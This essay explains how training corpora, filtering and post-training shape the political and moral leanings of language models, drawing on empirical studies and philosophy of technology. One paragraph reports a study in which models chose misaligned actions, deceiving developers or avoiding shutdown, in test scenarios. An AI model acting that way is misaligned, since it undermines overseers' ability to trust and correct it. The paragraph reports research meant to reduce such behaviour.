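# How training data shapes the perspectives and values that AI systems convey

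## How a language model learns from text

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large collection of it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Particular people wrote the training text, in particular places and for their own reasons, and the model picks up some of their preferences and assumptions. These then appear in the assistant's answers, advice and writing suggestions.

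An AI system's values are easiest to see in the advice it gives. Suppose a man writes that his mother is 84, has fallen twice since Christmas and wants to stay in her own house, and he asks whether he should move her into a care home. No reply can be both useful and neutral. A reply that stresses the risk of another fall puts her safety above her wishes, while one that suggests a stairlift and a visiting nurse puts her wishes first. A reply that advises him to consider his own job and marriage gives weight to something many families would put last. Even if the assistant only lists the considerations and leaves the choice to him, it has to choose which ones to include and in what order.

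Requests like this are common. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) sampled 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and classed 44% as subjective, meaning that the replies relied more on interpretation than on fact. Researchers can also measure how a reply ranks values. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), participants read AI responses to a dilemma about an exhausted aunt nursing a grandmother through chemotherapy, and rated on a six-point scale how much each response emphasised values such as responsibility and independent action.

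The ranking may differ from the one that people around the user would give. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten dilemmas about family, marriage, work and health to three leading assistants, on behalf of users from ten countries. On a five-point scale from collectivist to individualist, the advice averaged about three-quarters of a point more individualist than survey answers from the same countries. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria, but for Japan the advice was more collectivist than the survey answers.

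### From raw text to assistant

No programmer writes such a ranking into the software. A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. The weights start out random, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, and training adjusts them. Anything the finished assistant says about care homes comes from that training or from material supplied during use, such as the user's message or a web search.

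Developers first gather a corpus, the text the model will learn from. Most of it comes from the web, and developers filter out duplicates and text they judge harmful or poor in quality. Software then splits the remaining text into tokens, the units a model processes and generates. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For example, "caregiving" might become "care" and "giving".

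Pretraining comes next, and it is by far the longest stage. The model receives a stretch of text from the corpus and predicts the next token. Its prediction is a probability distribution, which gives every token in the model's vocabulary a probability, with all the probabilities adding up to one. After the words "We finally decided to move Mum into a", a model might give "care" a probability of 0.4, "nursing" 0.2 and "flat" 0.1, and spread the remaining 0.3 over everything else. The training software compares this distribution with the token the writer used, and changes the weights slightly so that this token would have received a higher probability. It repeats this process for trillions of tokens.

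This procedure does not distinguish facts from attitudes. A model predicts better once it has learned that "Paris" follows "the capital of France is" and which words people tend to write after "putting your mother in a home is".

To produce text, the software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text so far, runs the model on the result to get a new distribution, and draws again. The draws are usually random, so the same question can get different answers.

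The Allen Institute for AI has published nearly everything about its Olmo 3 models, so they give an idea of how much text each stage of training uses. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Next came midtraining, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture, meant to improve targeted skills such as mathematics and reasoning. Olmo 3's midtraining corpus holds 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the pretraining total. It favours code, mathematics and question answering, and the researchers included some instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later training. Another short stage then taught the model to handle long documents.

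The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. Given the question about the care home, it may answer, or it may continue the text as if it were an internet forum thread, with another worried son describing his own mother. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a study of Olmo 3 from the MATS research programme, calls base models capable but incoherent. It found that Olmo's base model went along with harmful requests, as one would expect of a program that only predicts the next token.

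Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers show the model example requests paired with responses it should imitate. The model still predicts tokens, but the tokens now come from responses chosen as good examples. Next, in preference optimisation, people, or models used in their place, compare two responses to the same request and mark the better one, and training makes responses like the preferred one more likely. One method is to train a separate reward model to score responses as people would, then adjust the assistant so that its responses score higher. Another is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a reward model. Olmo 3 went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, largely on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer.

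Post-training is short by comparison. Ettinger and colleagues count about 47 days for all the base-model stages of their larger model and about 9 for post-training. Post-training is also when a few people's idea of a good reply most directly affects the model. If the people comparing replies to the worried son keep preferring the one that defers to his mother's wishes, training pushes the assistant towards deference, whatever the corpus favoured.

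Researchers can follow this process if they have checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. For example, they can ask the same question of a checkpoint from before SFT and one from after it. Some developers publish a full set. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists downloadable weights from every major stage.

Most developers publish less. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the final weights, run the model and train it further, but developers often keep the training corpus secret. With a closed model, outsiders can only send requests through the company's app or programming interface. A product such as ChatGPT also adds content filters, web access and other software to its models, so its answers do not come from the weights alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes such a system from the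 model inside it. The report also finds that companies disclose little about their training data, and do so inconsistently. Much of what outsiders know about the effects of training text therefore comes from open models considerably smaller than the assistants most people use.

### Facts, stances and leanings

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two questions about immigration. "What is the current immigration rate?" has an answer that anyone can look up, and a model that gives the right number under many different wordings has learned a fact. "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" calls for a judgement. The stance of a single response is the position it takes on such a question, which can be support, opposition or neutrality. A response can mix facts and stance. A reply to the worried son might contain only true statements about falls, hip fractures and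 staffing levels, and still push him towards the care home through which facts it mentions.

A single stance reveals little about a model because it may result from chance or from the wording of the question. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on pairs of political questions that differed only in vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. The open-weight models switched sides in 16.9% of the pairs, and the closed models did so in 4.2%.

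A leaning is a consistent tendency, over many responses, to favour one side of a contested question. To measure it, Bhatia and colleagues ask a model 50 questions on each topic, collect five responses to each, and average the stances. If 70% of the responses support immigration, 20% stay neutral and 10% oppose it, the model leans in favour. They keep the three shares separate, which preserves differences that a single net score would hide. A model that supports immigration half the time and opposes it half the time would have a net score of zero, and so would a model that always declines to take a side, even though their users would have very different experiences.

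Saying that a model leans one way describes its output. A loaded die leans towards six in the same sense, without having any preference. Huang and colleagues use the word "value" similarly. They judge values from observable patterns in responses and make no claim about what the model is like inside. Whether language models could have beliefs or feelings is a separate question, and leanings can be measured without answering it.

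### The LLM judge

With fifty questions on each of 11 topics and five responses to each question, every checkpoint produces 2,750 responses. Few research teams can read that many by hand, so they give the job to a second language model, called an "LLM judge". Bhatia and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the question, the response and the topic, and had it classify the stance as support, neutral or oppose. Two authors then checked 100 of the classifications and agreed with 92%. That is somewhat reassuring, but checking an existing label is easier than assigning one blind.

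Checking a judge against human labels is necessary because it can show whether the judge errs in one direction. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used a pair of models to sort training documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. On human-labelled news articles, the pair correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, mislabelling many of the others as neutral. Left-leaning documents still outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus they examined. If the same error carried over to those corpora, the true imbalance is probably larger than reported.

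Errors like these can overturn a study's conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels. Even with the best models they tried, about 31% of the hypotheses came out wrong because a real difference vanished, a spurious one appeared, or the sign flipped. Classifying political ideology was among the riskiest tasks, with error rates above 65% in some set-ups. Models have improved since, but the study found that a model's labelling accuracy explained little of the risk, and that results near the threshold of statistical significance were the most fragile. A large difference between two models is therefore much more reliable than a small one.

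Human experts also disagree with each other, which limits how closely an LLM judge can be expected to match them. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports a test in which two experts and an LLM judge labelled what happened to a model's claim after a user disputed it. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.52 between judge and expert and 0.54 between the two experts. Much of the difficulty evidently came from choosing among four labels. When the researchers reduced the choice to whether the model had kept or dropped its claim, the judge matched the experts' shared verdict 85% of the time.

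Using several language models as judges reduces some errors. The two judges in Jeripity Venkata's study of family dilemmas agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.575), so any single score is unreliable, but the average over 840 responses is more reliable. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the judges share. Such a bias is a reasonable concern because language models learn from similar text, and only labels from people can expose it.

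### Correlation and experiment

Ceron and colleagues tested whether language models favour the same side as their training text in eight policy areas, including welfare, migration and environmental protection. For each area, they estimated how strongly the documents supported or opposed the policy, and how strongly the model did when it responded to statements from European voting-advice websites. The two sets of scores matched closely, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is the maximum. But each correlation is based on only eight points, so the estimates are very uncertain. For the model Falcon2, the plausible range is 0.46 to 0.98.

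Ceron and colleagues say that the link is associative and does not establish a cause. In their data, Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, SFT examples and preference pairs all lean the same way on all eight policies, so a finished model with that leaning could have got it from any of the three.

In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment that varied only the training text. They further trained one copy of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on political articles from Wikipedia and another on the matching articles from Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia launched by Elon Musk's company xAI. Both copies then debated simulated users. A panel of LLM judges, which were checked against human labels and never scored their own output, recorded how often each copy accepted a user's argument.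 The Wikipedia copy accepted left-leaning users' arguments more often than right-leaning users', by 13.1 percentage points, while the Grokipedia copy accepted right-leaning users' arguments more often, by 1.2 points. In a larger Qwen model, the gap in favor of left-leaning users was 8.6 points after training on Wikipedia and 0.1 after training on Grokipedia.

The training text caused the difference in results, since nothing else varied. It is less clear which feature of the text was responsible, because the two encyclopedias differ in authorship and cited sources as well as in slant. The experiment also doesn't explain why the original Qwen3-8B already favoured left-leaning users before it was trained on either encyclopedia.

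Researchers have to start from random weights to answer that kind of question. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did so in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion weights each, varying only the text about AI systems. To one model's corpus they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The model trained on the ordinary corpus picked the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the added documents picked it 9% of the time. On scenarios that none of the added documents covered, the rates were 40% and 6%, so the second model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

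Each of those training runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $40,000 at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues use. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) points out that isolating the effect of a single document in this way takes a complete pretraining run for that document alone, and a corpus holds billions of training examples. Researchers therefore usually estimate such effects mathematically, or change the text in bulk and work with small models.

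## In what sense data and machines can carry values

Experiments like that of Tice and colleagues show that training text changes what a model does, but they do not settle how to describe the result. Perhaps the text contains values and the model adopts them, or perhaps only people have values, and a corpus or a model is just something people made and use. Media researchers debated this question about data, and philosophers debated it about machines, well before ChatGPT.

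### Turning life into data

Datafication means turning human activity into data that people can store, count and use. *Big Data*, a 2013 book by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier, popularised the word and distinguishes it from digitisation. Google digitised library books by scanning their pages into images that people could read on a screen but computers could not search. It then datafied the books by running software that recognised the letters and produced text that programs could search and count. Language models learn from text in this datafied form.

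Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier mostly welcome the change. They admire Matthew Maury, a nineteenth-century American naval officer who used the winds and currents recorded in old ships' logs to chart faster routes. The captains had kept those logs for other reasons. Much training text was also written for other reasons. A man might post on a forum about his mother's falls to get advice from other carers, and years later a developer might use his post to train a model.

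The Dutch media scholar José van Dijck was more sceptical in a 2014 article. She used "dataism" to mean the belief that online platforms record human behaviour objectively, together with trust in the companies and agencies that collect and interpret the data. She objected that platforms influence the behaviour they record. A count of Facebook likes, for instance, depends on what Facebook shows people as well as on what they enjoy.

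Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias went further in *The Costs of Connection* (2019), describing "data colonialism". Colonial powers took land, minerals and labour as if these were free, and Couldry and Mejias argue that companies now take the records of daily life in the same way. They compare a website's terms of service to the Requerimiento, a demand for submission that Spanish conquerors read aloud, in Spanish, to people who could not understand it. They say they are comparing the taking of resources, not the violence. Even so, the analogy is imperfect, because a developer who copies a forum post does not deprive anyone of it, as a coloniser does by taking a farmer's field.

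Their complaint is also mainly about power and ownership rather than what the data contain. Whether a company had permission to use a corpus doesn't determine whether the corpus is a fair sample of opinion. Even one built entirely from volunteers' writing could be badly lopsided.

### How a dataset comes to favour one side

Critics of datafication also argue that a dataset's content depends on people's choices about what to record, which categories to use and what to discard. Suppose a care provider keeps records on old people who live alone. It records falls, because they lead to injuries and lawsuits, but not pleasant afternoons in the garden. Its form offers only "independent" and "needs residential care", so staff have to put a woman who manages well with her daughter next door under one or the other. The provider might also discard the carers' handwritten notes because they are hard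 to count.

Even an analyst with no prejudice will find plenty of evidence in the finished table about the dangers of living at home and none about its pleasures. The dataset carries a point of view in the sense that it makes one conclusion easy to support and another nearly impossible, whatever the analyst believes.

A web corpus forms in the same way, except that thousands of people and companies make the choices. Families in a crisis probably write about their situation more than families who are coping. Websites decide which posts to keep. Developers decide which languages and sites to collect, then filter the result, often in ways that favour some writers over others.

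One reply is that selective data can still be accurate, since every fall in the table happened. All descriptions leave things out, and omitting the soil doesn't make a road map less useful for finding a route. An omission matters only if it affects the question someone is using the data to answer. People can also correct for selection once they know about it. Pollsters who reach too few young people give more weight to the ones they do reach. People can change the categories too, as the US census did in 2000 when it began to let people tick more than one race.

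This is a good reply to anyone who thinks data are merely opinion, but correction has limits. Reweighting the falls table cannot recover the afternoons in the garden, because nobody wrote them down. Correction also needs a target. The pollster can match her sample to census figures, but nobody has agreed on what a training corpus should match. It might represent everyone alive, everyone who speaks the language, or the people who know most about each subject. These targets would produce different corpora, and choosing among them is a value judgement.

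### The neutrality thesis

According to the neutrality thesis, only people have values, and tools serve whatever ends people choose. Its best-known expression is the American gun lobby's slogan, "Guns don't kill people, people kill people."

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that technologies can embody political values. His most famous example is the bridges over the parkways of Long Island. According to Winner, the city builder Robert Moses had them built too low for buses in order to keep poor and black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, away from the beaches. Later scholars questioned both the motive and the effect, since buses were already banned from the parkways. The story now serves mostly as a thought experiment.

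Winner's other main example is a mechanical tomato harvester, developed by researchers at the University of California, that only large farms could afford. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 to about 600. Winner thought that research, invention and profit had reinforced each other in a way that consistently favoured big producers, without anyone setting out to ruin small farmers. A language model that picks up a leaning from its training data is therefore more like the harvester than the bridges.

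The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended the neutrality thesis in 2014, arguing that technological artefacts "do not have, have embedded in them, or contain values". He defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. He then asks where in a bridge a value could be. A blueprint of an overpass gives its height as one number among many, and nothing marks that number as racist. Pitt adds that even if artefacts could hold values, they would hold too many to identify, because designers, managers, accountants and salespeople all make decisions about a product, and every decision involves values.

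*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) replies that Pitt takes a metaphor literally. The usual claim is that a bridge's design by itself gives good reason to expect effects in line with some value, and hardly anyone thinks the value is physically inside the bridge. Solubility is similarly a real property of a sugar lump that anyone can test for, though nobody can see it. Pitt's point about numbers is also weaker than it looks. A speed bump's design reflects many considerations, such as cost, drainage and noise, but the wish to make drivers slow down explains its shape better than any of the others.

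### Intended, embodied and realised values

The speed bump example comes from Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology. In 2014 they proposed a definition of what it means for an artefact to embody a value, which van de Poel extended to AI in 2020. In his notation, an artefact x embodies a value V if "x is designed for V" and "(the use of) x is conducive to V". The conditions must also be connected, so that x serves V because it was designed for V.

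Van de Poel separates this from two things that people easily confuse with it. The intended value is the one the designers hope to serve. The realised value is whatever comes about in actual use. The embodied value lies between them, as the value "both intended (by the designers) and realized" when people use the thing properly, which roughly means as its designers planned. Van de Poel's examples show how the conditions work:

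| Artefact | Value or disvalue | Designed for it? | Proper use promotes it? | Embodied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea dike | Safety from floods | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bread knife | Killing | No | No | No |
| Badly made pacemaker | Human well-being | Yes | No | No |
| Recommender system that traps users in filter bubbles | Untruth | No | Yes | No |

The distinction explains why one accident does not show that a self-driving car is unsafe by design, and why a company's good intentions do not show that its car is safe. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the distinction to 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences, looking for gaps between the values that AI systems are meant to serve and the outcomes in practice. Sorting papers this way takes judgement. When three of the researchers separately coded a quarter of the papers, their agreement across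 the whole coding scheme averaged 0.62 out of 1.

An AI system that learns can change after its designers have finished with it. Van de Poel says that such a system "disembodies" a value if it adapts until it no longer serves that value, so he wants people to keep monitoring and redesigning AI systems. He also wants them to consider the surrounding rules and people as well as the software, because a system can embody a value through only some of its parts.

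### Machines that choose

Swoboda and Lauwaert think that AI makes the neutrality thesis harder to defend. Pitt ties values to decisions, and bridges make none. But an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal by choosing its own actions, ranks options and selects one. Swoboda and Lauwaert conclude that an agent embodies honesty if its designers build it to rank honest options above dishonest ones and it does so reliably.

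They support this with tests that Pan and colleagues ran in 2023 on 134 text-based adventure games. The player reads a scene and picks an action, and the researchers had labelled the actions for wrongs such as lying, stealing and killing. One program learned by trial and error to collect achievements in the games. A second version also had an "artificial conscience", a language model that scored each available action for immorality. The higher the score, the less likely the program was to take that action. This version behaved better than the first in ten categories of wrongdoing but worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. The researchers also gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a prompt telling it to be a good and moral person. It then behaved better in every category except deception, where it did slightly worse.

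These results show that designers can make some kinds of harm less likely, which is enough to refute the neutrality thesis as Swoboda and Lauwaert understand it. Pitt, who defines a value as an endorsement, could still object that a program can rank stealing below paying without endorsing anything. The disagreement is then largely about the word "value", because both sides can accept the same account of what the program does.

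Swoboda and Lauwaert set aside values that come from training data to concentrate on decision-making, but their example suggests that the two are hard to separate. The artificial conscience learned to score actions from scenarios that people had labelled using their moral intuition, so its ranking also came from data. A language model has no separate decision-making component that is unaffected by its training text.

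### Leanings that nobody chose

The makers of the artificial conscience wanted it to penalise stealing, but models also absorb much from web text that their developers did not intend. Suppose a developer trains a model on a large sample of the web, and the model unexpectedly comes to favour generous welfare spending because that view predominates in the documents. Under van de Poel's conditions, this leaning is not an embodied value, because nobody designed the model to have it.

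Van de Poel accepts this kind of result. He says that explicitly ethical agents designed "bottom-up", which acquire their values from their surroundings, start with no embodied values and may pick up bad ones. In 2014, he and Kroes had been more cautious, offering their conditions as sufficient for embodying a value but leaving open whether they were also necessary. A defender of the 2014 proposal could therefore accept that some embodied values are unintended.

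The stricter version has an awkward consequence, which the philosopher Michael Klenk showed with the example of a copied prototype. In a language-model version of his example, two companies train models with identical weights. One company chose its corpus for its political slant, while the other took whatever was cheapest. Users of the two models get the same advice, yet under this version only the first model embodies a political value. Users also could not find out which model they had. Even a published corpus would not reveal the motive behind it, since a developer might include Wikipedia because it is accurate, because it is free to use, or because of its politics.

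One response is to count the choice of data as design, and neglect as a choice. Developers decide where to collect text, what to filter out and how often to repeat each source. Once someone measures a leaning and tells them about it, they also decide whether to leave it in. Van de Poel partly supports this view. He quotes Winner's remark that unintended consequences are usually "not not intended", and argues that designers acquire a duty to redesign a technology when it keeps causing harm. But he says that such a technology fails to embody a good value, not that it embodies a bad one.

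His caution seems right, because knowing about an effect is different from aiming at it. Carmakers know that petrol cars pollute, but they do not build them to pollute. If knowledge were enough, bread knives would embody killing, since every manufacturer knows that a few customers will kill with them. The main advantage of treating neglect as design is that it identifies who is responsible for a leaning. It is less convincing as an account of what the leaning is, especially before anyone had noticed it.

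Klenk's solution is to drop the requirement of intention. He starts from affordances, the actions that an object makes possible or easier for someone in given circumstances. A chair, for example, affords sitting. On his account, an artefact embodies a value if it affords people some ability and there is reason to respond to that ability positively or negatively. An AK-47 makes killing easy, which is bad whatever its designer intended. This account handles the identical models well, since they afford the same things and so embody the same values.

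This account risks finding values everywhere. Klenk mentions a comic film about a murderer who spends years killing a man with a spoon. A spoon can be used to kill, but only with great difficulty, so the account has to consider how readily an object supports a use. Language models make the problem worse, because users can get most of them to argue almost any side of a question by asking. If that ability were enough to embody a value, a single model would embody socialism, libertarianism and the positions between them.

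To judge whether a technology carries values, it is better to ask which effects its design makes likely than which it makes possible. Swoboda and Lauwaert take no side on intention, but they report the critics' view that a technology is value-laden if its design makes effects in line with some value likely, whether or not anyone wanted them. A model's leaning fits this description, and researchers can measure it without knowing the developer's motives. They still have to decide which circumstances are normal. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that loaded wordings made some models switch sides, so a model may be likely to favour a policy with one group of users and less likely to favour it with another.

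This approach also has a drawback. If a system can embody a value that nobody intended, then people can no longer infer from the term "embodied value" whether the system's makers wanted it. People who hear that a chatbot embodies a political value will probably assume that somebody put it there deliberately.

### Speaking of bias instead

The third option is to speak of bias instead of value, as bias can exist without anyone intending it. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave the standard account in a 1996 article, *Bias in Computer Systems*. They call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, and they sort biases by where they come from.

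Preexisting bias comes from society and predates the system. It may enter through a deliberate decision, or unnoticed despite the designers' best efforts. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental program for rating job applicants. The program had learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and it marked down résumés that contained the word "women's".

Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology or from the way engineers work around them. For instance, developers of language models usually build the list of tokens from a sample that is mostly English. The same sentence can then take several times as many tokens in Burmese as in English. Burmese speakers therefore pay more when companies charge by the token, and they can fit less text into each request, although nobody meant to disadvantage them.

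Emergent bias appears only once a system is in use, typically because the users or their society differ from what the designers expected. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot built to pick up habits of speech from the people it talked to. A group of users coordinated to feed it abuse, and Tay posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages before Microsoft shut it down, less than a day after its release.

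Real cases do not always fit one category. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker studied an online advertisement for jobs in science and technology that its designers had made gender-neutral. Fewer women than men saw it because other advertisers were bidding more to reach young women and the software was designed to keep costs down. The bias depended on both the software's rules and the other advertisers' bids, so examining the code alone would not have revealed it.

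Friedman and Nissenbaum's account suits these cases because someone loses a job opportunity, money or fair treatment. It suits many leanings less well. A model whose answers favour generous welfare spending does not obviously discriminate against anyone, and neither does an assistant that gives individualist advice to a Nigerian family, even though that advice may conflict with what most of their neighbours believe. Calling these leanings unfair would require a further argument about how an assistant should treat people who disagree with its answers.

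It is clearest to use each term for the cases it fits. "Leaning" describes what a model tends to do, however the tendency arose. A "bias", in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense, is a leaning that treats some people unfairly. An "embodied value" is a leaning that designers aimed for and achieved, as Tice and colleagues did with their synthetic documents. A leaning can also become an embodied value later, if the developer discovers it, likes it and trains the next model to keep it.

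## Whose writing ends up in the training data

Many of an AI system's unplanned leanings probably start with the choice of training documents. No team could read trillions of tokens, so developers leave most of that choice to software. A typical pipeline downloads web pages, keeps those in the languages the developer wants, removes duplicates and pages with banned words, scores the rest for quality, and decides how often to use each source. Little of the text survives this process. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that DCLM-Baseline, a well-known open pipeline, kept 2.1% of a random sample of web text.

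These programs have no information about authors, but each step can still remove more of some people's writing than of others', because people from different places, classes and occupations write about different things in different ways. The political make-up of a corpus also depends on these steps.

### What crawlers can reach

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that gives away an archive of web pages. Its crawler follows links and saves the pages it finds, but it cannot read private messages, closed Facebook groups or anything else behind a login. People who write mostly in those places therefore contribute almost nothing. Common Crawl says popular sites also tend to be underrepresented because it tries not to overload their servers.

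Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. Crawlers don't have to comply, and some never check the file. Owners began using it to refuse AI companies' crawlers in August 2023, when OpenAI published instructions for refusing its own, GPTBot. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, counted almost 125,000 sites with rules for GPTBot that month and 578,000 by November.

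News publishers refuse AI crawlers much more often than other sites do. HasData's *AI crawler block index*, compiled by a web-scraping company, reports that 56.4% of news publishers refuse at least one AI crawler, compared with 10.3% of the 10,000 most popular sites. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) gives 64% for newspapers and 30% for retailers. The rate for the web as a whole is less certain. HasData found that 7.9% of popular sites refuse GPTBot, while StackFox's *Who's Blocking AI?* (2026) gives 17% for sites from the same popularity ranking. Refusals of Common Crawl's crawler matter more for open corpora. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry's technical standards body, reports such refusals at 41.3% of the sites IPTC monitors.

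Refusals therefore mostly remove professional journalism. They leave company blogs, press releases and outlets that want their text copied as widely as possible, which may include state-run media. The percentages probably overstate the loss so far, because refusing a crawler does not delete the pages it has already saved. The pool that Mohri and colleagues sampled, for instance, contains only pages from before 2023. Some publishers also sell AI companies the archives they close to crawlers.

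### Which languages survive

In June 2026, 49.7% of websites were in English, followed by 6.1% in Spanish and 6.0% in German, according to W3Techs (2026). A language's share of websites can differ from its share of text, because some sites are far larger than others. An English filter kept 28.2% of the tokens in Mohri and colleagues' sample of Common Crawl. That figure understates English's share of the writing, because the same content usually takes more tokens in other languages.

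Many languages barely appear in Common Crawl's web archive. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automated analysis of Common Crawl's statistics for a 2026 crawl, lists 122 language categories that each cover less than 0.1% of pages. Its estimate of the total number of speakers is rough, but the gap is clear for individual languages. About 65 million people, or 0.8% of the world's population, speak Gujarati as their first language, but it accounts for 0.0127% of the pages. Amharic, with about 35 million native speakers, accounts for 0.0046%. Common Crawl acknowledges that it has too much English and has asked speakers of other languages to suggest sites. One of its progress reports counted over 4,700 new addresses from 67 people, a small addition to an archive of billions of pages.

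Even these shares are estimates, because they rely on programs that can misidentify a page's language. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, tested eight such programs on web text in 109 languages, which volunteers had labelled line by line. They measured accuracy with F1, a score out of 100 that combines how much of a language's text a program finds with how often its labels are right. On the languages they were built to recognise, the programs averaged between 43.5 and 79.3. GlotLID, which covers the most languages, scored 68.6 on this web text and 96.5 on clean, professional translations in a partly different set of languages. For many smaller languages, developers have little except religious text to train these programs on, so the programs are more likely to mislabel a teenager's post full of slang than a passage from the Bible.

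Writing in English doesn't guarantee a place in the training data either. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected 10.3 million websites that had a page describing their creator. They ran ten filters, including four language detectors, on another page from each site. When they removed the pages that one widely used detector scored as least English, pages from eastern Asia were 2.4 times as likely to be discarded as pages from northern Europe. Some of these pages contained a translation alongside the English, and others had many local names that the detector mistook for another language. Asian pages still scored lowest after the researchers accounted for topic and length.

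Discarding non-English data can also make a model look better than it is. *FineVision* (2025) cites research on models trained on captioned images. Keeping only the English captions raised the models' scores on Western-centred tests but reduced their understanding of other cultures.

### Duplicates and banned words

Developers remove duplicates because models tend to memorise passages that appear many times in their training data. This mostly affects texts that many sites reprint, such as news-agency reports, song lyrics, legal notices and scripture. Most writers probably benefit, since a report that 500 newspapers carry no longer counts 500 times. But it could hurt languages whose online text is largely religious, because much of that text may be the same passages on different sites. There is less evidence about whose writing is lost at this step than at the others.

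Blocklists are cruder. When Google built the C4 corpus in 2019, it deleted every page that contained a word from a list of mostly sexual terms. This removed pornography, but also sex education and gay people's writing about their own lives. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested the list and three other filters on web sentences that mention gender or nationality. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, C4's list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. The figures for women and men were 61.4% and 47.3%. These rates would be far lower among all sentences, but the gaps suggest that the list flags sentences about some groups more easily. Two students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged, although two readers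 cannot represent the public.

Stranisci and colleagues measured mentions of a group, not writing by its members. A corpus might contain millions of posts about people in their eighties, nearly all written by their worried children. People in their eighties would then have written a tiny share of the corpus but would appear in it often, mostly as patients. A filter that deletes both insults aimed at a group and members' accounts of being insulted may leave text that portrays the group more favorably but includes less of its members' writing.

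### How a quality filter works

OpenAI used a simple quality filter to choose web pages for training GPT-3, its 2020 model. It assembled a reference set of writing it considered good, made up of Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. It then trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to tell this set from a random sample of ordinary web pages by their words. The classifier gives each word or short phrase a weight, positive if it is more typical of the reference set and negative if it is more typical of ordinary pages. To score a new page, it adds up the weights and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. OpenAI made low-scoring pages less likely to be kept, whereas some developers cut every page below a threshold.

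The classifier learns whatever distinguishes Wikipedia, books and popular links from other pages, including their subjects and tone, because nobody gives it a definition of good writing. Other filters keep pages that a small model trained on Wikipedia can predict easily. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes some newer pipelines that use an existing language model to rate pages against a written definition of quality.

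The effect on a minority can be large. Suppose group A wrote 900 of 1,000 documents and group B wrote 100, and a filter keeps 60% of A's documents and 30% of B's. That leaves 540 documents by A and 30 by B, so B's share falls from 10% to 30/570, or about 5.3%. In general, if B starts with a share *b* and the filter keeps fractions *k*A and *k*B of the two groups' documents, then

B's new share = *b* × *k*B / (*b* × *k*B + (1 − *b*) × *k*A)

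Only the ratio of *k*A to *k*B matters for this share. A much stricter filter that keeps 6% of A's documents and 3% of B's also leaves B with 5.3%. A second filter with the same ratio would reduce B's share to 2.7%, so several moderately uneven steps can nearly eliminate a small group's writing.

### Who scores low

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Students everywhere write about similar things, and the researchers could match most schools to census data about their area. Articles from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, though the separate effects were modest. With the other factors held constant, a school's average score was one percentage point higher if local home values were twice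 as high, or if the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. All the factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools.

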